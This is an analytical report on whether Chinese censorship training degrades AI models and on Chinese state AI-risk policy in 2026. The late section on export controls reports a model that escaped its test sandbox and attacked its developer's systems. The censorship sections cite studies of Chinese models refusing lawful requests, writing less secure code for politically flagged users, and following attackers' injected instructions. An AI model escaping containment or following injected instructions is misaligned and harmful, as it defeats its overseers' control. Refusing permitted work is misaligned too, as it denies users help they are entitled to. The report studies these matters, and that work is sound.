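Chinese companies that sell the same model to consumers and businesses would provide a fairer test. For each model, a researcher could calculate:

delay caused by the rules = (consumer launch in China − consumer launch abroad) − (business launch in China − business launch abroad)

If the consumer version arrived in China 100 days after its launch abroad, and the business version 30 days after, the estimate would be 70 days. Subtracting the business version's delay removes delays that affect both versions, such as those from a chip shortage or a decision to put foreign customers first. The estimate would be too low if officials had also required the business version to register, as they sometimes do.

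The CAC could make the wait much easier to calculate by adding each company's application date to the list of newly registered services it already publishes every couple of months. The dates still wouldn't show any quality a model lost when its developer retrained it to pass.

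## Whether censorship makes Chinese models less capable

Retraining a chatbot to pass the registration test may damage it in ways the test doesn't measure. If the damage is large, Beijing has to choose between controlling information and getting the growth it wants from AI. If it is small, Xi can ask officials for both, and worries about growth give him little reason to loosen the censorship.

Whether censorship makes Chinese models less capable depends on which ability researchers test, because a model can be bad at answering questions about Chinese politics and excellent at algebra. Foreign customers might also avoid a good model because they don't trust it.

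### Three ways censorship could do damage

Companies first filter forbidden material out of the text that a model learns from, as the registration standard calls for. Censors had already removed much of this material from the Chinese internet. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, give the example of protests, which are largely missing from Chinese digital text. A model trained on no text about a protest can't describe it accurately, so it will say it doesn't know or invent something. This should hurt answers on history and politics most, particularly in Chinese, and do little harm to a model's algebra. It should also affect anyone who trains on the same text, including an American company.

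Developers then train the model by rewarding it for refusing certain questions or giving the official answer, until it does so routinely. The facts may still be stored in the model. Refusals are only the most visible result. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, explained in an article about DeepSeek that the Party's policy of "guidance" also includes stressing some facts and drowning out others. The trained behavior may spread to other work, so that a model trained to be evasive about Tibet does worse on any task that mentions Tibet. The behavior is stored in the model's weights (its trained parameters), so people who download the model get it too.

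Finally, a company can put filters around the finished model, one to check the user's message and another to check the answer. Pan and Xu saw Baidu's Ernie Bot suggest a change of subject and then erase the conversation. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) traces censorship from the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, through messaging apps such as WeChat, to chatbots. Filters can block harmless messages by mistake, but they don't remove knowledge or skill from the model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it without them.

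Censorship might also make researchers more timid. That would harm future models without leaving any mark on the present ones.

### Answers about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations for each. The questions came from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No non-Chinese model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

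The researchers also counted answers that left out key facts. For the journalist Gao Yu, for example, an answer had to say that she was a journalist and had been arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed this check, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM had error rates of about 8%, no worse than the foreign models, so a model that refuses a lot doesn't necessarily make more things up.

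Thirty of the questions were on less sensitive subjects, which people can discuss fairly freely in China. On these, the refusal rates of Chinese and foreign models differed much less. This supports the view that censorship affects a narrow range of topics, though some of them are unexpected. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

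The study came out in 2026, but Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023, and most of the models date from that year. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, in versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. Four Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, refused 86% of the English requests when the cities were Chinese, 24% when they were in a foreign democracy, and 28.5% when they were invented. Kimi provided a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in China.

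The four American models in the test also refused requests about China more often, rejecting 23% of them and none of the ones about foreign cities. The Chinese models differ mainly in how strong the effect is.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to mobilise others, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. The effect seems to extend slightly to matching activities with no political content, where a request to organise people raised refusals by eight percentage points.

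Counting only refusals misses much of this. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers deflected the request, for example by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked current models hundreds of sensitive questions. DeepSeek's latest model refused many of them. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions. There were exceptions, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash, which answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

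The two studies tested different kinds of requests, which may explain why they seem to disagree about refusals. Ozerov mostly asked models for information and opinions, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity. A model could discuss a protest movement but still decline to draft its leaflets.

The German company Aleph Alpha got results closer to Ozerov's. In September 2026 it reported that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers on only 17% to 41% of 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). On the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

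The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures how many of the Party's talking points a model's answers match. Answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, matched about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. In an earlier test, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models did. That test used 190 questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates", so CAISI has an interest in the results. But Ozerov, who works for a private company, also found that Chinese models were more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

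*Controlling information in the age of AI*, by contrast, reports that three Chinese chatbots answered over 100 prompts almost identically in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. This may be because the study used finished chatbots, where filters can apply in every language, while CAISI usually downloads open-weight models and runs them on its own servers.

### Facts that models know and withhold

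Several results suggest that Chinese models often have the relevant facts, which they would lack if filtered data were the main cause. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the political requests instead of helping with them. Three models completed the task, and they correctly identified 95% of the requests to criticise the government without organising anyone. In the main experiment, the Chinese models still refused 42% of such requests.

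Belshaw's *So apparently I should be using ChatGPT* quotes an Economist article about the researchers Can Rager and David Bau, who asked DeepSeek about the Tiananmen protests. The model's written reasoning referred to its "fine-tuning" (the later training that shapes a model's answers) and to a duty not to mention misconduct by the Chinese government.

Two companies have also compared Alibaba's Qwen models before and after reducing their censorship, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Interpretic AI asked, in Chinese, 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set. A second language model judged that the original Qwen3.8-27B censored 98 of its answers (86.7%) and the modified version censored four. In Hirundo's comparison, which used a coding model and 500 questions the company had written, the share of censored or propagandistic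 answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0%.

Both companies publish the modified models, so they have an interest in reporting large improvements, and nobody else had repeated the tests by 1 November. Interpretic also cautions that a substantive answer may still be wrong. The drop from 98 to four therefore shows that developers can remove a model's tendency to refuse, but not that the model already had the right facts.

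Filtered data still has some effect. Fortune (2026) described a paper in Nature that identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for a case study of China's media. Such text can make American models more favourable to Beijing too, though Fortune noted that the research doesn't show that China deliberately manipulated them. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model tested. Pan and Xu asked each model the same questions in English and Chinese. All of the models refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if Chinese text were partly to blame, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models.

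Most of the censorship in Chinese models' answers therefore probably comes from training in how to respond, at least in models that people download. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM from before the generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the Chinese models released afterwards. They caution that their study can't prove the rules caused the difference, since ChatGLM came out of a university and its developers may have had other priorities.

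### Spillover into other countries' politics and computer code

Censorship in Chinese models can affect their answers about other countries, so it may limit their capability more than a narrow restriction would. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On sensitive subjects, roughly a third of Kimi's answers and a quarter of DeepSeek's switched to Chinese official messages. Some answers didn't mention the country in the question at all. Whether the country was friendly to China made little difference. Substantial official framing appeared in 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin.

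This makes the models less capable in a fairly ordinary sense. If a student asks about minority rights in another country and gets a paragraph about China's ethnic policy, the answer is useless.

Errors in computer code could be more expensive. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks. The security company added irrelevant phrases about who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Tibet, in 121 combinations. It sent each version five times, for 30,250 prompts per model.

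Without them, 19% of DeepSeek's answers contained security flaws, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek's figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%. The Tibet figure comes from only 250 answers, and a few of the 121 combinations would look bad by chance. But CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

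DeepSeek also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It often planned the whole program in its reasoning and then replied that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without any outside filters, so this behaviour must come from training.

CrowdStrike doubts that anyone deliberately taught DeepSeek to write bad code. It suggests, only as a possibility, that political training led the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association made its work worse. Researchers have seen similar effects elsewhere, when training a model in one narrow bad habit changed its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

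Booz Allen (2026), an American defence contractor, found a similar problem in newer models when it ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, according to SimIS's *What's in America's Code?*. Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, about 130%. On coding tasks that touched on subjects sensitive to Beijing, refusals ranged from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax M2.5, against 2% for Claude, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen found no proof that anyone had inserted flaws deliberately, and called its results a snapshot from one experiment.

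Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service many times and changed only the sentence naming the client. Attackers could exploit 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. But Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap of 11 tasks, so the figures probably exaggerate the problem in everyday use.

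It is also unclear how much of this comes from censorship. China's rules forbid chatbots from promoting subversion or separatism, but not from helping an American contractor. A model could write worse code for the Pentagon because of hostile articles in its training data, or because a few words about defence lead it to draw on a different kind of example. Hirundo's comparison is some evidence for a link, since the three gaps were no longer statistically significant after Hirundo reduced the political censorship. Even then, another gap remained between the US contractor and the neutral client.

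Hirundo's most direct test of capability used ten other programming tasks. The model wrote about as many working apps after the change as before, and about as many insecure ones. If political training had been holding back its programming in general, removing much of that training's effect should have improved the results. The test can't detect any loss caused by filtered data, because Hirundo started with a model that had already been trained on that data.

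### Scores in mathematics and coding

Chinese open-weight models do very well on tests whose answers can be checked. The table shows results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares two Chinese models with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the leading American models at the time. Z.ai is Zhipu's newer name. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
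|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96.4 | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 95.7 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 |

The three are nearly level in mathematics, but the Chinese models are much weaker on PortBench, which tests moving a program from one programming language to another. CAISI keeps the test private so that developers can't prepare for it. Censorship is an unlikely explanation for the gap, since the task isn't political. A shortage of computing power, or too much practice on public tests, would explain the gap better.

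A developer can make a model strongly pro-China and still get top scores in mathematics, as DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. *Model Audit*, a companion to the research on state media, ranks it as the most pro-China model in both English and Chinese, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. Even in English, the model described China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". In May, CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.3, which had the best score of any open model on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026).

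These scores rule out a large loss of mathematical ability, but not a small one, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have scored without the censorship.

### Trust and adoption abroad

Many foreigners use Chinese models anyway. The models are gaining users because they are cheap and capable, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026). CAISI found in its first evaluation that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. American companies increasingly build on Chinese open models to save time and money, Staunstrup reported for a Swedish news site in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* (2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence, according to Sherman (2026).

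An East Asia Forum article, summarised in IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), makes the opposing case. It argues that political requirements impose a "stability tax" on China's AI ambitions because foreigners don't trust the results. In support, *Chinese AI Models Distrusted Over Censorship* (2026) reports that DeepSeek refused about 85% of politically sensitive prompts, that its downloads fell from 171 million to 35 million, and that several governments banned it.

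The refusals are well documented, but they may not explain the fading interest in DeepSeek or the government bans. Interest would probably have faded somewhat after the excitement of early 2025 even without censorship, and users could switch to other Chinese models that are also censored. Governments also have security reasons for bans. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those running on American models to follow an attacker's malicious instructions.

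Kimi K2 Thinking is a small piece of evidence against the idea that censorship holds Chinese models back. It was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, yet a month after its release people had downloaded it from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same age. Most people who download models apparently don't choose them for how they answer questions on political subjects such as Taiwan.

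Cautious customers can also try to remove the censorship, with mixed results. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported more success. A DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but a new model trained on its output answered that the evidence showed they existed. Ozerov found that modified Qwen models lean less towards Beijing, but the original views still sometimes appear in their answers.

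Trust matters most to customers who can't check every answer. Ozerov found that in some routine tasks, models inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's latest image model did this too. A newspaper or foreign ministry might reasonably pay more to avoid such terms, while a company that wants help with its accounting software may not notice them.

### Whether a closed society can lead in AI

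People who think closed societies can't lead in AI can accept the scores above and still argue that mathematics tests reward skill at problems with known answers, whereas taking the lead requires ideas that nobody has tried. Researchers who have learned since school to avoid trouble may also avoid risky projects. A participant at the AGI-Next forum made much the same complaint about China's AI industry, but he didn't blame censorship. A shortage of chips also makes people cautious about experiments.

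They can add that AI is moving into work that has no known correct answers, such as advising a ministry on why a policy failed. An adviser that repeats the official line is worst at this job. Chinese censors have traditionally left up a good deal of criticism while removing calls to organise, partly because leaders learn from complaints what is going wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that a chatbot that refuses both criticism and calls to organise loses this information. On this argument, the censorship harms the Party itself, because its officials will use the same models.

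History partly supports the narrow view. Soviet leaders wrecked Soviet genetics by backing Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity, but the country's mathematicians and physicists remained among the best in the world. Dictators do the most harm to a science when it contradicts their doctrine. Nothing in the Chinese Communist Party's doctrine contradicts the mathematics of neural networks, so Beijing has good reason to leave that research alone.

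They can also point out that every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. American companies train theirs to refuse help with weapons and cyberattacks, and their models are still the strongest. The Chinese registration test also limits the damage by failing any chatbot that refuses more than 5% of the ordinary questions it should answer. When Chinese chatbots were still new, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* concluded that censorship had restricted the models' output without destroying their ability to answer open-ended questions, and that the best ones were close behind ChatGPT on topics that didn't trigger censorship.

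For the models people use today, the narrow view has better evidence. The strong mathematics scores, the small gap on less sensitive questions and Hirundo's ten unchanged coding tasks are all consistent with it. But the band is wider than this view holds, given what CEIAS found about other countries and CrowdStrike found about code. These effects still fall far short of making a model generally stupid, and Chinese developers can probably reduce some of them without giving up censorship. The claim about timid researchers might still be right, because none of these experiments tested it.

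If Beijing sees the evidence this way, it does not need to give up censorship to get economic growth. Xi's remarks on AI as an economic force and the reporters' warning about false information could then be part of the same policy.

### An experiment with twin models

A developer could settle most of the argument by training two models with the same design, computing power and amount of text. It would filter the first model's data and train that model to give answers that meet the registration standard, but do neither for the second. It would then test both in mathematics, coding, and subjects such as economics and the history of countries other than China. If the censored model did worse only on Chinese politics, the narrow view would be right about the models. If it also did worse in other subjects, and the gap widened when the developer repeated the experiment with larger models, censorship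 would hold the industry back more as it built larger models.

A third, otherwise identical model, with filtered data but no political training, would show whether the filtering or the political training caused any loss of capability. Filters that run outside the model are much easier to study, since a company can run the same model with and without them and count the harmless requests that fail.

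The tests would need many tasks to detect a small loss. CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified has a margin of error of 2.8 points either way, which is too wide to detect a loss of one or two points. To detect a fall from 75% to 74% reliably, a researcher would need about 29,000 tasks for each model, or fewer if both models attempted the same ones. Hirundo's ten tasks could reveal only a fairly large change.

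Testing how censorship affects researchers is harder. A Chinese company with laboratories in Beijing and Singapore could give both teams the same computing power and, after a few years, count how many of each team's methods other companies had adopted. But bolder researchers may be more likely to ask to move to Singapore, so the company would have to assign people at random.

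## What the Chinese state has done about AI risk since the speech

In the ten months after Xi's speech, Chinese officials drafted export controls on AI, promised a general AI law, published a new safety framework and founded an international organisation. They also agreed with Washington on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House. They did not publicly require any developer to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

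Chinese officials would have had reasons to take most of these steps even if none of them feared losing control of AI. A step is good evidence for one reading of the speech only if it would be surprising under the others. For example, holding back a powerful, politically obedient model would reduce sales without helping censorship, so officials who did it would probably be worried about what the model could do.

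### Where things stood in January 2026

China already had a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It started in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University. Its main job is to represent China in discussions with foreign specialists, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's paper on its founding. It can't stop a release or order a company to hand over a model for testing.

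In the same month, the leadership added AI to the national emergency plan, which also covers epidemics and cyberattacks. That September, TC260 published guidelines on how AI services should handle emergencies, according to AI Safety in China. TC260 also published its safety framework that month, jointly with the national computer emergency response centre (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Parts of the bureaucracy had therefore begun preparing before Xinhua's reporters told officials to act early, though TC260's documents were only guidance.

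The general AI law had stalled. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the government as much more cautious after an earlier wave of enthusiasm. Academics still argued intensely about AI governance, but apparently with little effect on policy. The CAC was in no hurry to write more binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks.

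In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence might escape human control but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The government's arms control white paper mentioned the danger of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, but did not discuss AI's use in cyberattacks or in weapons of mass destruction other than chemical ones.

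### A new framework, more standards and a court opinion

TC260's working group on AI safety met in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May 2026. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Proposed standards are not binding.

On 14 September, TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes new categories of risk and revised technical and administrative remedies. The guiding principle is to "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability", which is almost word for word the second recommendation in Xi's July keynote in Shanghai. Officials clearly turned a phrase of Xi's into guidance within two months, though it came from that keynote and not from his January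 speech at the Party School.

A few days earlier, Concordia AI had headlined an issue of its newsletter with the news that China's AI regulator was flagging loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Together with the new framework, this suggests that concern about dangerous abilities had spread from scientists to the agency that decides which chatbots reach the public. It supports the view that officials had loss of control in mind in September. It is weaker evidence of their thinking in January, because TC260 had covered loss of control since 2024 and would probably have updated its framework that autumn anyway.

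Other standards work has been more commercial. On 24 November, the State Administration for Market Regulation announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Forty-nine cover uses in particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and 29 cover common subjects, such as data governance and trustworthiness. China has also worked with several countries on a guideline for risks from generative AI, but the regulator's examples were deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data. A company that helps write a standard can often sell compliant products before its rivals do, so this work fits the growth reading best.

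The Supreme People's Court took a step with more legal weight in the autumn by issuing an opinion on who is liable when AI causes harm (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). For AI that exists only as software, a victim has to show that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous. The standard is stricter for robots and other AI with a physical body.

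The fault requirement protects companies from having to pay for every accident, which helps growth. The point about autonomy is more relevant to the worry about control, because it makes developers responsible for more of what a system does as people direct it less. But courts act after somebody has been harmed and sued, so they can't make a company check whether a model will resist being shut down before the company switches it on.

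### A general AI law, promised three times

Officials revived the idea of a general AI law in 2026. In March, justice minister He Rong said the government would speed up research into legislation on AI and other fields. On 31 July, Jiang Yi, spokesman for the economic planning agency, said the agency would speed up the legislative process for an AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026).

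On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the agency's high-technology department, gave the fullest statement. Caixin reported that Wang promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, with further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of an AI system.

Standards for the "whole life cycle" could matter a great deal, because they could cover training and internal testing, which the registration test leaves out. The promise to manage risks over the whole life cycle was already in the five-year plan in March, so Wang was repeating it and saying that officials would carry it out faster.

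Foreign reports made the statement sound more dramatic. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest of news reports, describes the planned rules as among the most comprehensive efforts to address AI escaping human control, but gives no timetable. Caixin's account of Wang's remarks doesn't mention AI escaping control. Wang made them at a briefing on new sources of economic growth, and a Sina report from the same morning led with an appeal for countries to develop safety standards together.

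Jiang had also made the July promise in a speech about growth, last in a list that began with innovation and applications. All three promises could therefore come from a government that wants clear rules so that companies can invest. By early November China still had no single AI law.

Scholars have been quicker to draft a law. In the spring, a group at Nanjing University proposed a short "basic law" that would set principles and leave the details to later regulations, according to AI Safety in China. It was the third such draft by a group of legal scholars, and a team at Zhejiang University published another in October. Wang's phrase "basic, comprehensive" resembles the Nanjing proposal. If the government chooses that model, the law itself may include little about loss of control, since any testing requirement would come in the later regulations.

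### Official influence on the release of models

The CAC can already keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argued in August that China therefore already has a way to block the release if one of its companies builds a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. But nobody has shown that officials have used this power for that purpose.

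The clearest claim of Beijing's "willingness to slow model releases" came from Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, in a July newsletter carried by the Sinica Podcast. She cited it, along with tighter regulation and a hard line on Nvidia chip imports, as a sign that Xi puts stability ahead of short-term gains, but she didn't name a release that officials had slowed. In a separate discussion, the Trivium China Podcast described the state as weighing the competitiveness of Chinese models, frightening questions about cybersecurity, and controllability.

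The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu had met officials to discuss restricting foreigners' use of the most advanced Chinese models. The meetings also covered tougher penalties for stealing the technology. The aims were to protect national security and keep hold of the technology, and American models such as Mythos had increased the concern. Officials could have these aims without worrying that a model might escape human control, since limiting it to Chinese customers doesn't make it easier to switch off.

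Then, on 16 July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several combined benchmarks, behind one Anthropic and one OpenAI model, according to AKE's *China* (2026). Officials who had been discussing restrictions days earlier either approved of the release or let it happen. Xi endorsed open source on 17 July. Two weeks later, Jiang praised DeepSeek's and Moonshot's trillion-parameter open models and said people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times.

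This release is the best evidence against the strong version of the loss-of-control reading. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody, including the CAC, can recall them or shut down every copy. A government that mainly feared uncontrollable AI would probably stop such releases first. The release also fits badly with a strict political reading, because users abroad can retrain the model to give whatever answers they want about Taiwan.

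The spread of Chinese open models fits very well with the interpretation that Xi's speech was about growth. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, according to Just Security. Schaefer called the popularity of Chinese open models a once-in-a-generation chance to get the rest of the world using Chinese technology.

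Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against treating that question as settled. He pointed out that Xi listed openness first and control second among his recommendations, and that the government insists on both even when it knows they conflict. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, thought Beijing might introduce "tiered governance", which would presumably mean treating riskier open models more strictly.

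Chinese AI companies have also started restricting their own models. Concordia AI noted in September that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot later restricted Kimi's help with cyberattacks. In December, MiniMax withheld some abilities of its new M4 model from the general version and offered them only to selected research institutions in China. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma Jingjing, 2026) reported the company's reasons. In tests, M4 had broken cryptographic schemes with no publicly known weakness. It had also combined several software flaws to escape its isolated environment and attack MiniMax's own systems.

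M4's behaviour is very close to what Zhong Yan described in *Qiushi*'s commentary on the Hugging Face incident, and MiniMax probably lost some customers by holding back abilities. An expert quoted in Ma's article in the state-run Global Times called the new restrictions "self-initiated", but companies sometimes volunteer for what officials have privately requested, so the state's role is uncertain. If officials did tell MiniMax to hold back abilities, that would be strong evidence for the loss-of-control reading. The newspaper's approval at least suggests that restraint of this kind is politically welcome.

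### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, the ministries of commerce and science proposed controls on exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power, 23 of them in AI. Companies may not export technologies in the banned category and need a licence to export those in the restricted category. The list was a draft for public comment, but the ministries immediately began requiring companies to register exports in advance, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in a Chinese current affairs magazine.

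Some entries concern dangerous uses. The ministries would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities. They would also ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category, and of high-performance AI agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or sensitive government work.

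For other large models, a company would need a licence if the model met any one of several conditions:

- Its training used at least 10^26 calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.
- It was trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data.

The ministries exempted technology that is already public, for example through an open-source release. That exemption changes the outcome for most of the leading models, as the table shows. The assessments are Rong's, and the exact size of Kimi K3 comes from AKE.

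| Model | Parameters | Condition met | Weights public | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes | Open version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Size | Yes | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten ranking | Yes | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | No | Licence needed to transfer or deploy it abroad |

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article in ChinaTechNews, cites a social media account affiliated with state television as explaining that foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. On 22 October, the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Officials had cleared two of the best-known developers within six days of publishing the draft, so the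 registration can't have slowed them much.

Rong traces the controls largely to Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the planning agency's investment review office prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus confirmed that the deal was off. Rong concludes that keeping hold of the technology now comes first in Chinese AI governance.

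That explanation covers most of the draft. The controls would stop a company from selling its best agent to an American rival, but not from running the same agent carelessly in China. They are the most forceful step of the year, and they mostly protect China's economic and strategic position and have little to do with censorship. The entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities show some concern about misuse, but only when the technology leaves the country.

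Catherine Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the flow of models, though it was not doing so. On that view, the draft is about control in the sense of the state's authority over Chinese companies.

To define a restricted agent, the ministries had to measure autonomy, and their measure is also relevant to loss of control, though probably by accident. An agent qualifies if it can split a job into at least 20 linked steps, with 80% accuracy in the planning and 90% success on the individual steps. Another sufficient condition is that at least 60 agents can work together at once and meet set limits on speed and consistency. China's safety rules contain no numbers like these. Officials now have a draft method for identifying highly autonomous AI, but they have proposed using it for border controls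 rather than for oversight of laboratories.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and for a year no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation is based. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

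The agreement makes the organisation an independent intergovernmental body that follows the principles of the UN Charter. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction, according to Xinhua's *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (2026). Xinhua's summary includes no power to inspect laboratories or set limits on models.

The programmes Xi announced in his keynote the next day were about access to AI. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather warning system for 30 countries. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a July report from Fudan University by Yao Xu and colleagues (2026), explains the thinking behind this focus on access. They treat security as a "bottom line" that countries must hold, but expect governance to deal increasingly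 with how poorer countries can obtain and afford AI. They also argue that Western governments have played down safety, citing the renaming of the British and American safety institutes.

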